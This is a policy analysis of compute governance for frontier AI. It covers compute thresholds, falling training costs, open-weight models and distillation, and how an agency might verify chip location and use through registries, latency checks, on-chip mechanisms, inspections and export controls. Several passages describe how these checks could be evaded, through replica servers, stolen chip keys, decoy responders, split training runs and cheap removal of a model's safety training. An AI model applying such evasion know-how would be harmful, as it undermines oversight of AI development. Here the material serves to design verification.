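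Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, an estimate it labels speculative. If that is right, the most capable model OpenAI had released by August 2025 fell below Belfield's threshold, so the company would not have had to notify a regulator before training it. The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is therefore strong evidence against judging a model by the size of its final run, but only weak evidence that chips matter less.

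### How fast the compute requirement falls

Better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measured this using more than 200 evaluations of how well language models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted text from two standard collections. The compute needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of about three each year. Over the same period, added compute improved models more than better algorithms did.

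Predicting text is a narrow test, and the data end before reasoning models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a wider range of evidence, with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models have taken all the same tests, so they first fitted a statistical model that places every AI model and every benchmark on one scale. They then related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

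*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain in capability from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used one training recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore keep capability *C* constant while reducing ln(*F*) by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which cuts the compute *F* to about a sixth.

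The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no fall to a 50-fold fall per year, mostly because the three Llama generations give different values of *k*. The first two imply fivefold and fourfold falls per year, while Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold fall. The 2025 paper treats the Llama 3.1 result as suspect but finds no good reason to exclude it. Without it, the central estimate would be only slightly higher than the 2024 one.

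Evidence from image recognition also points to the lower end. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a finding that the compute needed for a fixed score on a standard image test halved every nine months, a fall of about 2.5 times a year. At the other extreme, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of up to 60 times a year for AI capabilities. Three and six are reasonable working figures, but the fall could be much faster.

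A developer with few chips may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested older and newer training methods at different scales and found that the newer ones helped small models much less than large ones. For models at the level of a transformer trained with 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, all the innovations it tested together cut the compute needed by less than a factor of eight. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from an older design to the transformer accounted for 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. This suggests that progress comes in occasional jumps separated by long quiet periods, which a smooth annual rate hides.

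These findings imply tighter limits on hobbyists than on states. A government confined to a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run would still use ten billion times as much compute as those small models did, and at that scale better methods save a lot of compute.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today. If the compute required falls by a factor of three each year, a developer can train an equally dangerous model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after about 2.1 years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, a developer can do so after about 1.3 years. The table also shows how long the training run would take on 1,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and running at 40% of that speed.

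| Years from now | FLOP needed, falling 3 times a year | Time on 1,000 chips | FLOP needed, falling 6 times a year | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 7.9 years | 10<sup>26</sup> | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.6 years | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 11 months | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 80 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 107 days | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 13 days |

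A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cover this model today but would stop covering it within months. Regulators would have to cut the threshold by the same factor each year to keep up. The limit on chip purchases would weaken too. Belfield's agreement restricts only large quantities, and 1,000 chips seem harmless when they would need eight years to complete a dangerous training run. Three years from now, the same chips could complete an equally dangerous run in two weeks to four months.

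Belfield, by contrast, would raise the threshold over time. If regulators raised it fivefold each year, in line with the growth in training compute, it would reach 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP after two years. On the slower estimate, the dangerous model would need only 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by then, so a developer could train it with less than half a percent of the compute that triggers a notice.

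Regulators could raise the compute threshold over time to catch the models most likely to have new and unknown abilities, or lower it to catch models with abilities already known to be dangerous. They could use both thresholds, but the falling one would soon cover many ordinary developers. They could also test every widely used model directly, which costs more and happens after training.

Some dangerous changes to existing models take so little compute that no threshold on training would catch them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Under the EU's rules, someone who modifies a model has duties only if the modification is significant, and this one used almost no compute.

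### Open-weight models and distillation

A state does not have to train a dangerous model if somebody else publishes one. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and these models follow the best closed ones closely. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January; its earlier estimate was three months. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

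The gap is longer on some individual skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Overall scores may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, since developers can train for popular public tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, has rebuilt its main index to make this harder, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

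Some of these developers use remarkably little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is about a quarter of the figure for GPT-4, yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's capability index and GPT-4 scores 126. Grok 4, released six and a half months before Kimi K2.5, scores 147 and used roughly 86 times as much compute. Even if the compute needed to reach a given score fell sixfold each year, that would explain a factor of less than three over that period. Part of the remaining gap may be error, because the Grok 4 estimate is speculative. xAI may also have used its chips inefficiently, since GPT-5 did better than Grok 4 with far less compute.

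Another possible explanation is distillation. A developer gives a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one to imitate the answers, so the weaker model gains ability without repeating the training that produced the stronger one. The weaker model's FLOP count leaves out the compute used to train the stronger one, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate of algorithmic progress. Their estimate may therefore overstate how much compute a follower needs to catch up.

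A developer that relies on distillation needs access to a better model, so it can follow the frontier closely but has trouble overtaking it. Consistent with this, ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be twice as far behind if they could not follow American ones. A company could slow distillation by keeping a model internal or limiting who may use it, neither of which involves chips. Under Belfield's plan, a regulator could delay a release for safety reasons, which would also delay imitators.

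Publishing a model's weights helps states with few chips even more than distillation does, because they then need only enough hardware to run the model. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train, as Barnett notes, but a cluster of just a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Epoch AI expects the abilities of frontier models to be widely available within a year in models small enough to run on a personal computer.

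### Training across several sites

Developers have usually put all the chips for a training run in one place, but that is changing. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company needed more compute for GPT-4.5 than any one cluster could provide and "had to go to multicluster training", according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes. Frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing methods that reduce the amount of data separate sites must exchange during training.

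A company like OpenAI would join several large data centres mainly to get enough electricity when no single site can supply it, and inspectors can still find each site. The danger to an agency is that a developer could join many clusters that are each too small for anyone to monitor.

Scher and colleagues would allow unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s. One such cluster would need about 50 years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Fifty of them (800 chips in total) could do it in a year if they lost no time exchanging data. In practice they would lose a good deal of time, but less as methods for training across clusters improve, so a limit on cluster size alone becomes weaker.

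Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, discusses several responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower their maximum permitted size, though a lower size limit would mean tracking many more owners. Internet providers could look for the unusual traffic produced by a training run split across sites, though a skilled developer might disguise it. Intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly.

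Belfield's chip treaty is less exposed to this problem than MIRI's cluster limit, provided the treaty counts all the chips in a country. A state that spreads 100,000 chips over a thousand buildings still has to import 100,000 chips. However, the chips would be harder to find after delivery, and domestic rules that require reports only from large data centres would not cover them.

### What chip control can still achieve

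#### Holding a state back from the frontier

Chip control is best suited to keeping a state behind the leaders. Everyone can use a published algorithm, but a leader with ten times the chips can apply it to a training run ten times as large. The equation from Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper gives a rough estimate of that advantage. With *k* at 0.168, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. The most capable models have been improving by 0.55 a year on the same scale, so a tenfold advantage equals about eight months of progress, and a hundredfold advantage equals about 17 months.

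The frozen fleet in the earlier example fell to about a sixteenth of a leading cluster's compute after three years, but by this calculation the state's models would be only about ten months behind. The estimate assumes that the state learns of new algorithms as soon as the leaders do. It would be further behind if companies kept their methods secret or if it could not run enough experiments, and closer if it could distill the leaders' models.

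A lead of less than a year can matter a great deal in commercial or military competition, so Belfield's penalty still matters to some extent.

#### Keeping a state from a fixed dangerous capability

Chip control can only delay a state's access to a particular dangerous ability. A state limited to a tenth of the compute that a dangerous model first required would wait 1.3 to 2.1 years for better algorithms to make up the difference. It could get an equivalent model sooner, however few chips it had, if a company published the weights after six months or a thief stole them and passed them on.

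The length of the delay therefore depends mainly on who releases or loses a model first. Security rules and release decisions do more to prolong the delay than the chip treaty does, and they have to cover the companies that publish the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Even perfect control of weights would not help for long if the compute needed to train a model kept falling, because the state could eventually train its own.

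Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, concludes that governments would have to restrict research into more efficient training and prevent anyone from creating a catastrophically dangerous model. He argues that once such a model exists, its owner cannot prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy, so governments would have to monitor models running on even small clusters.

A temporary delay still has some value. Six months would give software companies time to use a new model to find and fix weaknesses in their products before an attacker could use an equivalent one. The same delay would help less against biological weapons, since a country cannot develop and stockpile new vaccines or build better screening labs in that time.

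#### Limiting how many copies a state can run

Limits on chips also restrict how much a state can do with a model it already has. Suppose one running copy of a large model needs eight chips. A state with 1,000 chips could run 125 copies at once, and one with 100,000 chips could run 12,500. Having only 125 copies would seriously limit a government that wants to attack thousands of computer networks at the same time, watch a whole population or automate much of its economy, though it would be ample for a terrorist who wants instructions for making a weapon.

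The limit on copies weakens over time, but states with more chips keep their relative advantage. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Much of that comes from cheaper hardware, price cuts and smaller models trained for longer. Better algorithms alone reduce the compute needed to run a model at close to the rate they reduce the compute needed for training. A state whose chips could run 125 copies this year might therefore run several hundred equally capable ones next year without buying more chips. Rivals with much larger fleets would benefit from the same improvements.

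The number of copies may also affect how quickly the compute requirement falls. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could improve algorithms rapidly just by running, without a large new training run. A state with few chips could run fewer of these automated researchers and test fewer of their ideas, so it would depend more on discoveries made elsewhere. It would fall further behind if the leading companies stopped publishing them.

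## Can an agency verify where chips are and how they are used?

A limit on a country's chips has little effect unless someone can count them, and a rule about training runs has little effect unless someone can tell what the chips are computing. An agency would have to find out where each chip is, who is using it and what for. Knowing one of these may not reveal the others. For example, a chip can be in the building named on its export licence while a banned company rents it over the internet, and a lawful owner can use a chip for an undeclared training run.

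A chip's location is easier to check than who uses it or what they use it for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten methods that the US government could introduce within about a year. Three of the six methods for checking location get the highest rating for effectiveness, while none of the four for checking users or uses is rated above medium. The ratings are judgements, since Avellar and Grunewald did not test the methods.

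### Registries and random audits

A chip registry would list each advanced AI chip's serial number, owner and location, from manufacture to disposal. No international registry exists yet. American export filings record what a company has shipped over time, not which chips are in a data centre today. Only one class of approved data centre has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) thinks a registry would take engineering effort but no new research.

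Recording a chip at the factory is easier than tracking it through the server builders and resellers that handle it afterwards. To track it, an auditor compares contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records. A smuggler can forge all of these, so Avellar and Grunewald rate paperwork checks as weak on their own. They also doubt that American officials could trace chips through foreign resellers without help from foreign governments. Belfield's agency should do better, because each buying country would have agreed to track the chips on its territory.

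Inspectors can test a registry without looking at every chip. If a share *d* of the listed chips is missing, and an inspector checks *n* of them chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one missing is:

1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a fraction *d* of the chips is missing, the probability that *n* random checks all land on chips that are present is (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 1% are missing and the inspector checks 300, that probability is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% are missing, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

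The number of checks needed to detect the loss of 1% of a country's chips hardly depends on the size of its fleet, so 300 checks work as well for a million chips as for 100,000. But 1% of a million chips is 10,000, enough for a large cluster. To detect the loss of the same number of chips, the agency must check more chips in a larger fleet.

The formula holds only if the inspector can recognise a fake. If fakes pass half the time, the probability of catching a 1% loss with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar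 and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and, for stronger proof, having a chip confirm its identity cryptographically while running.

Honest owners will also fail some checks. At one American computing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 advanced GPUs a year because of faults. If an owner forgot to record a year's replacements at that rate, a check of 300 chips would find at least one missing about three times in four. The agency would have to ask for an explanation before accusing anyone of diversion.

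Inspectors could ask owners to send in chips instead of travelling to check them. Under a "random return request", the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip with a given serial number to a nearby office, which would check it and send it back. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using American embassies and consulates, starting in places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. Nobody has used this method for export controls. Two days may be long enough to fly a chip back from a neighbouring country, so they suggest requiring an established courier, whose records would make it harder to send the chip from the wrong place.

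### Locating a chip by its response time

An agency could check a chip's location far more often over the internet. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the American policy institute IAPS, judged this the most promising way to locate AI chips.

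The method relies on the speed of light, which limits signals in optical fibre to about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 500 km of the server. Moving a chip 8,000 km, as from Europe to China, would delay its reply by about 80 milliseconds, which is easy to measure. Belfield gives the extra delay for such a move as a "few microseconds", which is far too low.

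A fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow reply does not show that it is far away, because indirect routes and network congestion also cause delay, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes. Measurements from several landmarks can usually narrow the chip's position only to a country, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). That may be too coarse near a border. For example, a 5-millisecond limit on replies to a server in Hanoi would also admit chips in parts of southern China.

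The agency would have to choose how much delay to allow. It might allow 20 milliseconds to avoid failing honest owners with poor connections, but a dishonest owner with a direct fibre line could then keep a chip up to 2,000 km away. More landmark servers would permit a tighter limit. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. Ansari, citing the same IAPS report, gives less than $1 million over several years for setup and maintenance. At $40,000 per chip, $12.5 million would buy about 300 chips.

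A cheat could also take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements, or copy the secret key out of a chip. A decoy in the approved building could then use the stolen key to answer location checks while the real chip was used elsewhere. Nvidia did not design its security features to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify chips without a key. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike. Their program makes the parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. Before the sale, the maker would record each chip's results for many random starting numbers. The verifier would later send the chip one of these numbers, using each only once so that the owner could not replay an old answer.

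In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs was right every time. A working system would have to tell millions of chips apart, at different temperatures and after years of use. Timing is a harder problem because each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of only 10 milliseconds, or 0.3%, would be enough to conceal a move of 1,000 km. An owner could also conceal such a move by finding a slightly faster way to run the program.

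Location checks also cannot locate a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip cannot reply until somebody installs and connects it. A missing reply does not prove smuggling, but it gives inspectors a reason to visit.

Response-time checks are already in early commercial use. Nvidia built software that measures communication delays between chips and Nvidia's servers, starting with its Blackwell chips, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. In late November 2026, the company said it would require some foreign AI cloud companies to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, and would visit customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as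 the company in the earlier training example owns. Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The industry had resisted making such checks compulsory. In March 2026 the US semiconductor industry's association called the location requirements in a proposed US law untested and possibly unworkable. But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Google may have had a similar system for its own AI chips by 2025, according to two anonymous sources in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

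An international agency could not adopt Nvidia's tool as it is, because other governments would have to trust an American company's servers and software. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, and Nvidia denies there are any. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says several countries would have to jointly audit the hardware and software to build confidence that neither contains a hidden backdoor.

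### Who is using the chips

A seller can check a customer's identity before delivering chips, as a bank does before opening an account. The seller asks who the customer's owners and directors are and how the chips will be used, and checks the names against lists of banned companies. Avellar and Grunewald propose that in risky cases exporters also use software to search corporate records for hidden links. An independent auditor could then check whether the exporter had made these checks.

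A new company with a clean record can still deceive the seller. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. The check also ends with the sale, but if the owner rents out a chip, its user can change every hour. Cloud companies would therefore have to check their own customers and report the largest ones.

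Cloud companies already know who pays them and how many chips each customer uses. But a customer can split its work among several companies so that none of them sees all of it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. The agency could combine reports from different countries, since a customer may rent chips in several.

### What the chips compute

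The simplest way to check use is to calculate from billing records how many FLOP a customer used. This is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the running time. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report these totals twice a year. A total would show that a customer had enough compute for a run above Belfield's threshold without revealing anything about the model. But a developer that owns its data centre has no cloud company to report on it, so the agency would need another way to check its figures.

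Power and network data can provide some independent evidence of how chips are used. Ansari cites a study in which software distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested the software against an owner who disguises the work. A developer can also split a training run into smaller jobs. A RAND analysis cited by Ansari found that the 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP used to train BLOOM, an openly published language model, could appear as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

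#### Accounting for every chip-hour

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a stricter method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a log of what its chips did, and inspectors verify as many of the entries as they can. The owner then has to show that the unverified chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

In the earlier example, a fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 29 days, or 8% of a year, to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Its owner would have to account for more than 92% of the fleet's time to rule out one secret run of that size. With a million chips, or a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the owner would have to account for more than 99%. Accounting for chip use becomes harder as companies buy more chips and as better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous model.

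Inspectors could verify an entry in the log by repeating part of the work. During a training run, the developer saves copies of the model's weights and records which data it used between one copy and the next. Inspectors pick some of these intervals at random, repeat the training and compare the results with the saved weights. A match shows that the declared training took place, but inspectors still need the accounting to show that the chips had no time for anything else.

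The repeated work exposes the developer's weights, data and methods, so it has to take place on computers that both sides trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that rival countries would build and guard together, but none exists. In theory, a developer could instead provide a mathematical proof that reveals only that its claim is true (a zero-knowledge proof), but producing one for a large training run takes far too much computation.

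#### Devices attached to existing chips

Inspectors could also attach their own equipment to a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes devices that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Separate power sensors would help estimate how much computing the chips did in total. Governments could inspect these devices before installation and fit them to chips already in use. Power sensors do not show what the chips are computing, though, so a developer might disguise one kind of work as another.

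A more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor beside the AI chip inside a sealed case. The processor monitors what enters and leaves the chip and can confirm that the chip is following an agreed rule. If somebody opens the case, the device erases its keys or disables the chip. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

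Other experts are much less confident. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports a range of estimates for verification hardware that rival states could rely on, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### Controls built into the chip

On-chip mechanisms could report on a chip's work or limit it.

**Remote attestation** lets a chip prove which chip it is and what software it is running. Nvidia's H100 has a key built in at the factory, starts only signed firmware and can send a signed report to an outside computer. Cloud customers already use such features to protect their data. But Ansari notes that the H100's protected mode does not support work spread across many GPUs, which includes every frontier training run.

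**Networking limits** would let a small group of chips exchange data quickly while slowing their links to all other chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips. Such a group could answer users' questions, because text takes little data to send, but could hardly exchange the updates that a large training run needs.

The limit would have to be very low. A full set of updates for a model with a trillion internal numbers, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At 1 gigabyte per second, a limit the US government once considered, sending it would take about 33 minutes. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, a training run for a much smaller model, in which separate sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. At 1 megabyte per second, sending the two terabytes would take 23 days, but the group could still send more than 200,000 short words each second. Images and video would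 need more capacity, and the limit would have to fall as methods for training across sites improved.

Belfield suggests controlling chips after their sale through **expiring licences**, permissions that must be renewed. In a RAND design that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence had expired would run at 1% of its normal speed, so 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000. Another design scatters 10,000 small locks across each chip, so that a cheat would have to defeat many of them. Each lock needs about 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up only 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per lock leaves enough room for defences against electrical attacks.

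Buyers would have reason to worry about security. Nvidia argues that any secret backdoor creates "dangerous vulnerabilities", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). An attacker who stole the signing key for the licences could threaten a whole country's data centres. Location checks carry less of this risk because they can report that a chip has moved without being able to switch it off.

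**Multi-party approval** would divide that power among several governments. A large training run could start only after all of them, or an agreed majority, had signed a digital permission. If every government had to sign, one could block a run by not replying. Under a majority rule, a government could lose control over chips on its own territory. Ansari found no prototype and no worked-out plan for choosing the governments or managing their keys.

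### Inspections that protect secrets

Human inspectors can do much of this work without new chips. Scher and Thiergart write that governments could immediately let inspectors count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to detect any that leave. They think greater access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector standing beside a server needs its secret key less.

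Companies and governments would want to restrict inspectors' access, as they do at nuclear sites, because even the number and location of a country's chips could reveal strategic secrets. The agency would therefore want inspectors to learn whether a site complied and as little else as possible.

Cameras can cover the racks and doors without showing the engineers' screens. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in sight of another, so that the second records anybody who tampers with the first. The IAEA already watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers. Inspectors could add laser scanners that detect movement around the racks, so that a cheat would have to deceive several systems at once.

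As a cheaper check, a staff member could carry a camera through the building while an inspector abroad gives directions. Because AI can now produce convincing fake video, the inspector might ask to see a particular rack or a code written down a moment earlier. Avellar and Grunewald still rate video checks below in-person visits.

Some electronic methods can also limit what inspectors learn. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a device that would measure its own position and report only that it was in a permitted area. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar approach to safety tests, in which the developer supplies a model, the evaluator supplies secret questions, and both agree on the program that combines them on a protected chip. Each side sees only the result. Recent chips can already do some of this, but the board does not consider them secure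 against every state.

### How much of this is ready

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and rated them on a scale from deployable to speculative. The methods already available mostly suit a national government dealing with companies under its own law. The methods that matter most for a treaty, such as counting operations on the chip or proving what a training run did, still need research. The main exception is physical inspection, which would serve a treaty well and needs no new technology.

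| Method | Ansari's rating | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable | In use for export checks, but no international inspectors for AI |
| Cloud usage records | Deployable | Kept for billing, with no international reporting |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Proposed |
| Location by response time | Near-term in software | Early commercial use by Nvidia |
| Remote attestation | Near-term for commercial use, research needed for treaties | In commercial use, but not secure against states |
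| Proofs about training | Research needed | Early protocols, none ready for frontier runs |
| Expiring licences | Research needed | Designs only |
| Networking limits on the chip | Speculative | Proposed |
| Multi-party approval | Speculative | Proposed |

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If work had begun in 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread between about late 2031 and 2034. The agency would therefore have to rely on inspectors, records and response times for its first several years. Ansari roughly estimates that the countries that now control chip production could lose the power to require such features between 2032 and 2036.

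#### What a state could defeat

How ready a method seems depends on who might try to cheat. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart imagine the United States and China checking each other and assume that the most capable governments will try to defeat every method. On that assumption, they conclude that the great majority of the methods they studied need years of research. They rate response-time location as highly feasible but expect it to take two to four years to develop. Avellar and Grunewald, who also consider American export enforcement and commercial smugglers, think it could start in about one year.

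Ansari sorts potential cheaters into three groups. Companies trying to avoid paying a fee or filing a report will mostly look for faults in the software. Well-funded criminal groups could also attack individual chips with commercially available equipment. Governments can open a chip in a specialised laboratory and alter its circuits or read its keys. If each chip had its own key, they would have to repeat this for thousands of chips to conceal a large training run. A government could do more damage by secretly inserting a fault during design or production, because the fault would affect every chip in a batch.

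No chip can resist every attack, so Ansari thinks governance hardware should aim to leave evidence of tampering. Nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way. A seal can't keep material in place, but inspectors who find one broken know to look further. This standard may be enough for most countries that would buy chips under Belfield's treaty. It is much less reassuring for the United States and China, because either could finish a training run before inspectors had worked out what the evidence meant.

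### Undeclared sites and chips made elsewhere

All the methods described so far start from a chip or site that the agency knows about. This limitation proved serious in Iraq, where IAEA inspections of declared facilities missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The IAEA later began to consider all the information it had about a state, instead of checking each facility separately.

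An AI agency could look for hidden data centres by their power consumption, or from the air by the heat they give off. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead, because a country can split a training run across many small sites, but the chips all come from a few factories.

Chips sold before the registry starts are harder to find. The Wall Street Journal alleged that the Singapore company Megaspeed helped move about $12 billion of Nvidia processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025, according to Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China*. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws, and Nvidia has called the known diversion insignificant. $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips at $40,000 each, which could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about ten days. A registry that started in 2027 would not include them unless their owners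 declared them or governments traced them through sales records and informants, as the MIRI plan proposes.

A country that designs and produces its own AI chips, as China does, need not register them with the agency, build in its controls or let them communicate with its servers. Satellite images and electricity data can show that a chip factory exists and is running, but not how many AI chips it produces. To count the chips, inspectors would need access to the factory and its production records. Without that access, the agency would have to rely on estimates. If a country made a million advanced chips a year and the agency's estimate was 10% too low, the agency would miss 100,000 chips, enough for a large training run.

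## Does tightening export controls now preserve the option?

An agency that could count every chip may be ten years away, and it would still depend on a few exporting governments to withhold chips. Belfield argues that governments need not commit to the agency yet. He expects the United States and its allies to strengthen their chip export controls in any case, because both American parties support them. Stronger controls would let the same few governments keep control of advanced chips, and they could later use that control to back the agency.

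He sets out four phases. The exporters would first set up a chip registry, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then audit suppliers and later require on-chip mechanisms. They would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the fourth phase. A government that worries only about smuggling to China has reason to carry out the first three phases.

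For the argument to work, three conditions must hold:

- The exporters still control the best chips when an agency exists.
- The agency can use the tools that governments build to enforce today's controls.
- The exporters are willing to trade access to chips for common safety standards, when they could ask for something else.

### From the first controls to the diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. On 7 October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and some equipment for making them (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). It tightened these rules in October 2023, including for chips sold in other countries to companies based in China.

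In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls and extended them to more foreign-made goods. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) says the aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry. An agency, by contrast, would want a restricted state to qualify and start buying chips again.

The nearest precedent for conditional access is the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, 2025). Exceptions would make it easier to supply buyers in countries that raised no security or foreign policy concerns, and data centres could apply for approved status. The rule also set security requirements for storing chips and restricted exports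 of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

Some of the rule's reasons were close to Belfield's. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), warns that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. But the rule's criteria were a country's relations with the United States and how well data centres guarded their chips. Belfield would also consider whether a country regulated its largest training runs.

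Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So nobody found out whether countries would change their behavior to get chips on better terms.

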